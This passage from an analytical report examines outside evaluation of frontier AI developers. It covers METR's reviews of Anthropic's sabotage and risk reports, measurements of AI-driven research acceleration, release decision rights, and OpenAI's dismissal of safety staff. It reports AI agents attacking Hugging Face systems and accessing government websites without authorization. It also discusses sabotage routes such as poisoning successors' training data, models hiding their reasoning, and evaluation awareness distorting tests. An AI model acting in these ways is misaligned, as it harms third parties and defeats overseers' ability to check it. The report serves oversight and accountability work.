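Anthropic was also in early talks for Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked, to become an evaluator. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

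Anthropic gave METR wider access but limited what it could publish, heavily redacting the November study. METR reported that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

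## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about catastrophic risk from its models. The reviews assess these arguments more than the models themselves. METR considers whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning support its conclusion, and separately whether METR agrees with that conclusion. In May 2026, METR agreed with a conclusion but found Anthropic's case for it inadequate.

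### The 2025 pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

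METR began its review on 20 August 2025 and finished on 28 October. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's teams, sample data from alignment tests, and answers to an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo about the early Opus 4 snapshot. METR wanted to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked staff to volunteer, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

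METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and changed nothing. Anthropic had cut some passages about how it trains models and how they differ between generations, along with a few others, from the public version of its report. METR had read the cut passages and thought the cuts reasonable.

The checklist led to the most important correction. METR had asked whether training put pressure on the models' chain of thought, which could teach the models to leave bad intentions out of it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic later described in a system card how it had dealt with the problem in three models.

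This is one of the clearest cases of influence by an outside evaluator. Anthropic's first answer suggests that the people responding did not know the fact, METR asked its question before Anthropic published, and METR recorded the sequence in a document that Anthropic reviewed. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind, and noted that Anthropic had suggested steps toward this for future models. But the correction improved an argument about two models already on the market, and neither METR nor Anthropic describes a safeguard or release that changed because of it.

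Anthropic dealt with many of METR's other criticisms before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of which were new. Anthropic acknowledged editing its report in response to the reviews. Two of the remaining significant issues were about detection. METR thought that a model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing it down, and that Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its tests.

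### Claude Opus 4.6

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model Apollo had declined to assess formally, the main disagreement was again over evaluation awareness. METR worried that the model's awareness had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. Anthropic had shown METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

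METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's review is dated 12 March 2026, 35 days after the release. Those weeks of use were good evidence, but they came after Anthropic decided to release the model.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, one from 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. It recommended that readers use its review of the February version, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revision. Anthropic therefore revised the report during METR's review, probably partly because of METR's comments.

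### The May 2026 review and the missing answer

The next review concerned the danger that AI might take over research and speed it up beyond what people could manage. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show that the model was unable to automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

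The crucial question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with using the answers to rule out danger:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%.
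- Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and labeled the key table as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could encourage low answers.
- Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not do the same with those who had given reassuring answers.
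- In METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity, people had been poor judges of how much AI affected their work.

After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The correction barely changes the total, but Anthropic's public description of its main evidence was wrong.

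Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research. METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up progress enormously without doing so, for example if it did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology.

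METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. If Anthropic's rules had required METR to find the written case adequate before release, Anthropic would have needed to produce more evidence. But the review came after the model's release, and it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

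METR received Anthropic's supporting material on 6 March 2026, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. The original version described the risk report as it stood that day. The updated version took into account corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and dropped one significant issue, the miscounted answer, and one minor issue. Both versions included the problems with the survey's scale and wording and the objection about acceleration.

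Comparing the two versions shows which corrections METR expected, but not whether Anthropic made them. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, before METR's review began, and no revised edition with the corrections is publicly documented. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. It redacted nothing and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way.

### A threshold based on the speed of progress

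On 8 July 2026, ten weeks after METR delivered the review, a new version of Anthropic's policy took effect with a revised threshold for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. It compares this with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.
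- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

The acceleration test covers the possibility that METR said the February report had missed. The test came after METR's criticism, but that alone does not show that the criticism led to it.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company progressing at double speed would therefore achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

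This demands much more of researchers than working twice as fast. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If researchers' labor and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, as she assumes, the speed-up in labor has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or between 4 and 9 times. Because the easiest discoveries also run out sooner, she thinks the current speed-up in labor might be about 10 times, though she calls this very uncertain.

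### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR measured the acceleration itself. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power, staffing and AI use, employee surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR had recommended in May that Anthropic report this kind of evidence, such as research spending and the efficiency of its methods over time. But the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

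The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Central estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
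| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison with their models misleading.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic system card gave an estimate of about 1.7, and adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could have concluded that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Outsiders could not have made this measurement without Anthropic's data.

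Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes this as the judgment of most, but not all, of the METR staff involved. The benchmarks were becoming too easy for the newest models, and METR was unsure how far the results applied to less clearly defined work. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that its expectations biased its judgment.

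METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration in progress. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

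### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In an August announcement covered by Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed.

The private version of the same risk report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

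METR published its review of this part of the August report on 5 November, alongside the eleven-week study. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR's central estimate of 1.9 does not settle the matter, because its interval runs from well below two to well above it. The wording of the policy matters as well:

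- Anthropic has to observe or expect a doubling, so a measured rate of 1.9 could be enough if the company expects the pace to keep rising.
- Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest it had previously sustained. METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow then. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.
- AI does not have to cause the whole doubling. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI alone would have raised the rate to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. That is short of two, but 80% is plausibly the "substantial" share the policy requires.

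A reasonable person could decide either way, and under the policy Anthropic is the one that decides.

Anthropic's public wording changed in the week METR published. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have legal reasons to list possible risks broadly in such documents, so this is weaker than an admission, but it is much more urgent than the August wording, "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had finished its fieldwork by then, so its findings could have influenced the change, but so could Anthropic's own figures, which were already close to two in the summer.

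METR's conclusion was therefore not entirely new to Anthropic. The clearest effect of METR's review was that outsiders learned that an evaluator with internal data thought progress had roughly doubled, and that Anthropic's private assessment had been less reassuring than its public one. Anthropic could have redacted its private wording from the review but apparently chose not to.

### What crossing the threshold requires

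Under Anthropic's policy, crossing this threshold activates the company's promises to delay "highly capable" models, though those promises depend on competitors, and it does not require a pause. Crossing it can also make an outside review mandatory, but METR had already carried out such a review, so crossing the threshold would have added little scrutiny.

The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to do at this level. It would:

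- pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, and test whether its auditing methods work;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty program combined.

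Many of these are non-binding goals from Anthropic's safety roadmap.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

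There is no public evidence that METR's November findings led Anthropic to delay a model, restrict internal use or add a safeguard. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings. On 12 September, almost eight weeks before METR published and while its team was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He cannot have been responding to the finished report, though he may well have been reacting to the same internal data.

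### More access and more redactions

The two reviews of the August report show how quickly METR's access changed. Jurkovic and colleagues published the first, on misalignment, on 20 October. They called it relatively lightweight because they had read only Anthropic's internal report and had agreed to the work before the company announced wider access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The reviewers could judge the reasoning behind such claims but could not investigate the company to check them. Anthropic could still veto the review, although METR had said in the spring that it wanted to limit the company to redactions.

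For the 5 November reports, METR had extensive internal data and the private risk report. METR's redaction notice does not mention a veto, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's October terms allowed it to disclose this removal. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

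METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The material it could not discuss included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were also redacted. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate in some detail, but they must trust METR on the 80% figure, which bears directly on whether the threshold has been met.

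Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. The best evidence about why a company's research is speeding up is also what a competitor would need to copy it, so the evidence most useful to evaluators will often be the hardest to publish. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping the material private, and outsiders cannot tell whether it removed more than safety required. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Lawmakers could then check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

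Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could investigate. The original plan included checking how the company divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have helped show whether Anthropic was putting more resources into safety as its research accelerated.

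METR disclosed two pressures on its judgment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

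## Decision rights inside the developer

METR could tell Anthropic that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold, but only people inside Anthropic could decide how to respond. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a few people decide whether to release a model. Each company held back a model in 2026, but neither is known to have done so because of an outside evaluator.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

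OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, sets out a procedure for models that might enable severe harm:

1. Staff test the model and report on its capabilities. If it is dangerous enough to need safeguards, they report on those too.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee inside the company, reviews the reports. It can ask for more evidence, including tests by outsiders. It then recommends deployment, or recommends further safeguards or different conditions.
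3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

The advisory group can't stop anything by itself. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster". An outside evaluator has less direct influence, since its findings are evidence for a group that only advises the person who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company "may" seek outside opinions to help the group. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's approach draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. This acknowledgment is firmer evidence of METR's influence on OpenAI's rules than the resemblance between the two companies' policies.

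OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, executives brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of allowing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business and has "an effective approval right" over the business's safety and security actions. According to Delaware News (2025), it can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

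It is unclear how often the committee uses its approval right. Such a right suggests that the company needs the committee's consent, but the 2025 framework describes a committee that reviews decisions executives have already made. OpenAI's 2026 document still refers readers to the older description. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer.

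The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important concession. An outsider would struggle to enforce it, because a director could sincerely believe that releasing a model on time serves the mission.

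Executives can also reorganize the staff who supply the evidence. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's head of preparedness had left the role and that the company had consolidated safety governance under the advisory group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

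### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic gives most of the responsibility to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Earlier versions of its policy gave them the final say on deployment, and they now approve the company's risk reports. The officer is a senior employee, so this arrangement does not give anyone independent of the company control over a release.

Anthropic's board oversees its executives. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, has indirect control because Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of the board. It could in principle replace directors who let executives take unacceptable risks. It can also request outside reviews of risk reports, but it has no published power to veto a particular release.

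| Who | Formal power | Publicly known use to hold back a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | None |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Makes the final decision | Probably the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Unknown; its chair declined to say |
| OpenAI's board | Can reverse a decision | None |
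| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve risk reports | Probably the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Anthropic's board | Oversees executives and approves policy changes | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses directors; can request outside reviews | None |

The "probably" in two rows reflects who has the authority. Neither company has named the person who made the decision.

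### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had equally capable models.

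The evidence came mainly from Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such findings are unusually persuasive inside a company because engineers can confirm that a vulnerability is real without having to determine what the model intended.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that its responsible scaling policy did not require the restriction, so the executives used their discretion. They restricted the model because they were already persuaded, but the policy would not have stopped a different management from releasing it.

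METR played at most a small part in Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. Its machine-learning test of the model and its March test of Anthropic's internal monitoring both came before the decision became public, but neither measured the model's ability to break into other people's computers, which was Anthropic's reason for the restriction. METR's results may have informed Anthropic's view of other risks, but nothing suggests that Anthropic would have released the model widely without them.

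The restriction also hurt Anthropic less than a complete hold would have. Anthropic could still supply the model to some of the world's largest companies, and the announcement drew attention to how capable it was. The restriction also did not stop Anthropic's own staff from using the model, and they had been working with an early version since February. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of that version. This gave outsiders very little time to contribute, and METR's tests of the model in March came too late to influence the review.

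### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of safety staff changing a release. On 28 September 2026, the company announced that it was holding the model back because of concerns its researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

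The researchers raised the concern before the release, OpenAI acted on it, and OpenAI documented the link. No publicly documented METR or Apollo evaluation has met all three conditions for a delay. But other pressures also favored a delay. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Without these pressures, the researchers might have had less success.

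Jain was also one of several senior OpenAI employees who had signed the July letter on pacing AI development. thezvi lists the company's chief scientist and chief research officer among the others. Researchers with concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra were therefore bringing them to managers who had already said publicly that the world might need to slow AI development.

Outside evaluators may have indirectly contributed to the delay. A month earlier, METR had described how OpenAI's agents persisted with impossible tasks until they attacked another company. The report gave readers good reason to worry about a more persistent model. But OpenAI does not credit METR with the delay, and its own staff had investigated the same attack.

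### The rush to test GPT-4o

Insiders had much less effect on GPT-4o. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to launch the model in May. Members of the safety team told the newspaper they had felt pressured to hurry. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release.

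OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One person involved in the tests said that the tests were adequate but that the company should not work that way again. The model does not appear to have caused a catastrophe, so OpenAI may have been right about the risk. But because the launch date was fixed, employees who had access to the model, knew it well and took part in the process could not get more time and were left to confirm a decision already made.

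OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already existed when GPT-4o launched, but the board did not create its Safety and Security Committee until 15 days later, and Sam Altman was one of the committee's original members. METR and Apollo could not have supported the staff in time either, because they tested GPT-4o only after its text version was public.

### The board that could not remove Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive, which was the strongest formal power anyone could have over the company's decisions. On 17 November, four of the board's six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

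The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the removal, also signed the letter. Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

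The board did not use its power to stop a release. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said, however, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If they did not know about the launch in advance, they could not have decided whether to delay it.

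OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but employees, investors and a business partner could make that right too hard to use. A safety committee's veto would also depend on whether such groups accepted it. The episode does not prove that a veto would fail, because delaying one product would provoke less resistance than dismissing a popular founder. The board had also explained very little, so staff had no safety argument to weigh against their loyalty to Altman or the value of their shares. An outside evaluator's published finding might give a future committee such an argument.

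OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework the following month. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a hierarchy in which the board sat above the chief executive, who could override the Safety Advisory Group. This gave the board a defined role in decisions about dangerous models just after its directors had found how hard it was to overrule the chief executive.

### The dismissals of October 2026

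At the start of October 2026, within days of delaying GPT-6.1 Astra on its researchers' advice, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry.

The three published a letter on 8 October, and each gave a separate account of the reasons:

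- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denied it. The letter describes him as having removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
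- Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told reporters that each had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to the press, a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations that the company keep working with outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor its models. METR declined to comment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's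 commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. The accounts are also partly compatible. Someone whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions will often have to judge quickly what is confidential, and could break a rule without meaning to harm the company. A company with a legitimate concern about leaks could still enforce its rules more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. Wang's case differs from the other two because, even by her own account, the stated reason was unrelated to METR.

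OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for what it called a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a safety document for comment after checking it for sensitive material, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. That June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for better protection for people who raise concerns. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

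### Why evaluators need people who can talk

An access agreement can give evaluators a model and a set of records, but not the knowledge of what to look for. Employees know which datasets are incomplete, which tests their team stopped trusting and which training runs produced odd results. For instance, METR's team learned of a possible reason for the agents' cooperation in the Hugging Face attack from an OpenAI researcher's remark.

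Interviews also let an evaluator check the company's official statements. METR managed only one interview during its 2025 review of Anthropic. A single interview is not enough, because one person's account could match the company's and still miss a problem that another team knows about.

A modest loss of candor can do great damage here. Imagine that five employees know about a flaw and that each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears about it from at least one of them is 83%:

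1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

If a colleague's dismissal makes them cautious and the chance for each falls to 5%, the evaluator hears about it only 23% of the time:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

These figures are hypothetical and assume the employees' choices are independent. The evaluator would have the same contract, desks and computer accounts in both cases, so the public would see no reduction in access.

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI might use their case to end its work with METR or give evaluators much narrower access. The work with METR did not end at once. METR published the results of its test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter, and OpenAI let Apollo begin its pilot in November. In December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This is more consistent with the researchers' fear of narrower access, but nobody has shown that the dismissals contributed to it.

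### Two researchers who moved to METR

Some insiders concluded that they could do more from outside. Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, left at the end of August 2026 to join METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both planned to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions. They warned that capabilities were growing faster than safeguards and public oversight, and called on companies to disclose more about incidents.

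In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he thinks competition pushes every frontier developer to invest too little in safety, even though many employees are frightened of what they are building. A company that slows down alone expects a less careful rival to take its place, and companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Governments could remove that legal risk, but Benton doubts they will have the political will while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible, which would change the companies' incentives.

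Benton argues that any insider's influence is limited, though he does not describe Anthropic overruling him about a particular model. Even an employee who fully persuades management has influenced only one company, and the others may respond by speeding up. An evaluator that works with several developers, and whose findings reach lawmakers, might influence all of them.

His former colleague Jacob Coxon took a more public route, announcing on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown. A resignation can attract attention quickly, but the person who resigns gives up access to the evidence. Benton and Engels may regain some of that access through METR, though only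 as much as developers agree to give.

These moves bring METR people who know how developers train and test models, and therefore what to ask for. But each developer loses someone who might have raised a concern before the next release, and critics who already object to METR's social ties with company staff have another example.

### Insiders and outsiders compared

Insiders' main advantage is that they learn about problems early. Anthropic's staff saw the defect in the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot themselves, and OpenAI's researchers recognized the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside knew. Insiders can also watch a model throughout training, while an evaluator may have access to it for two weeks. But they still miss problems: OpenAI missed warning signs, and Anthropic overlooked a fourth incident.

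Very few insiders have a say in the decision. Most safety staff can only advise, as METR does, and the people they advise also control their careers. Their advice had little effect on the schedule for GPT-4o. It worked with GPT-6.1 Astra, when executives were already under pressure to be careful. With Claude Mythos Preview, the executives themselves were convinced. The three cases suggest that insiders can hold back a model when management is receptive, but that their formal position gives them little protection when management is not.

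The public can believe outside evaluators more easily than a developer's own staff. A senator could cite METR's account of what OpenAI's agents had done because OpenAI had not written it. Outside evaluators are not fully independent, since developers set the terms of their access, but an OpenAI employee could have made the same claims only with the company's approval or at serious risk of being fired. Outside evaluators can also compare companies, though METR has done little of this so far. When it assessed four developers together, it avoided inviting comparisons between them.

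Developers can ignore an outsider more easily than they can ignore their own staff. A company faces bad press if it launches a model over METR's objections, but it may lose people it needs to build the next model if its senior researchers object. OpenAI employees showed how strong the threat to quit is in 2023, although they used it to restore Sam Altman as chief executive, not to stop a product.

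Outside evaluators and company staff have worked well together on smaller decisions. Anthropic's staff fixed weaknesses in the company's monitoring as METR's researcher found them, and corrected their answer about training pressure after METR asked for details. In both cases METR asked something that Anthropic's staff had not asked or had not pursued, and the staff had the access and authority to act on it.

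No documented case shows this cooperation delaying a release, but it plausibly could. A safety team that wants another month of testing has a stronger argument if an evaluator independently reached the same conclusion, and executives would find it harder to overrule the team if the evaluator could publish. Before the launch, the finding has to reach someone who holds a decision right, and not only through managers who want to go ahead. The closest existing arrangement is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request reviews, though those reviews need not come before a release. OpenAI could create a stronger one by having evaluators report directly to Kolter's committee, which already has the power to halt a model.

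## METR's time-horizon measurements as public pressure

METR's best-known work is a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR can add a model once the public can use it, without persuading anyone at the developer, and the developer can't redact the result. The chart can influence developers only through the people who read it.

### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it in three steps:

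1. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had no such times and used researchers' estimates.
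3. They had each model try each task about eight times, then fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

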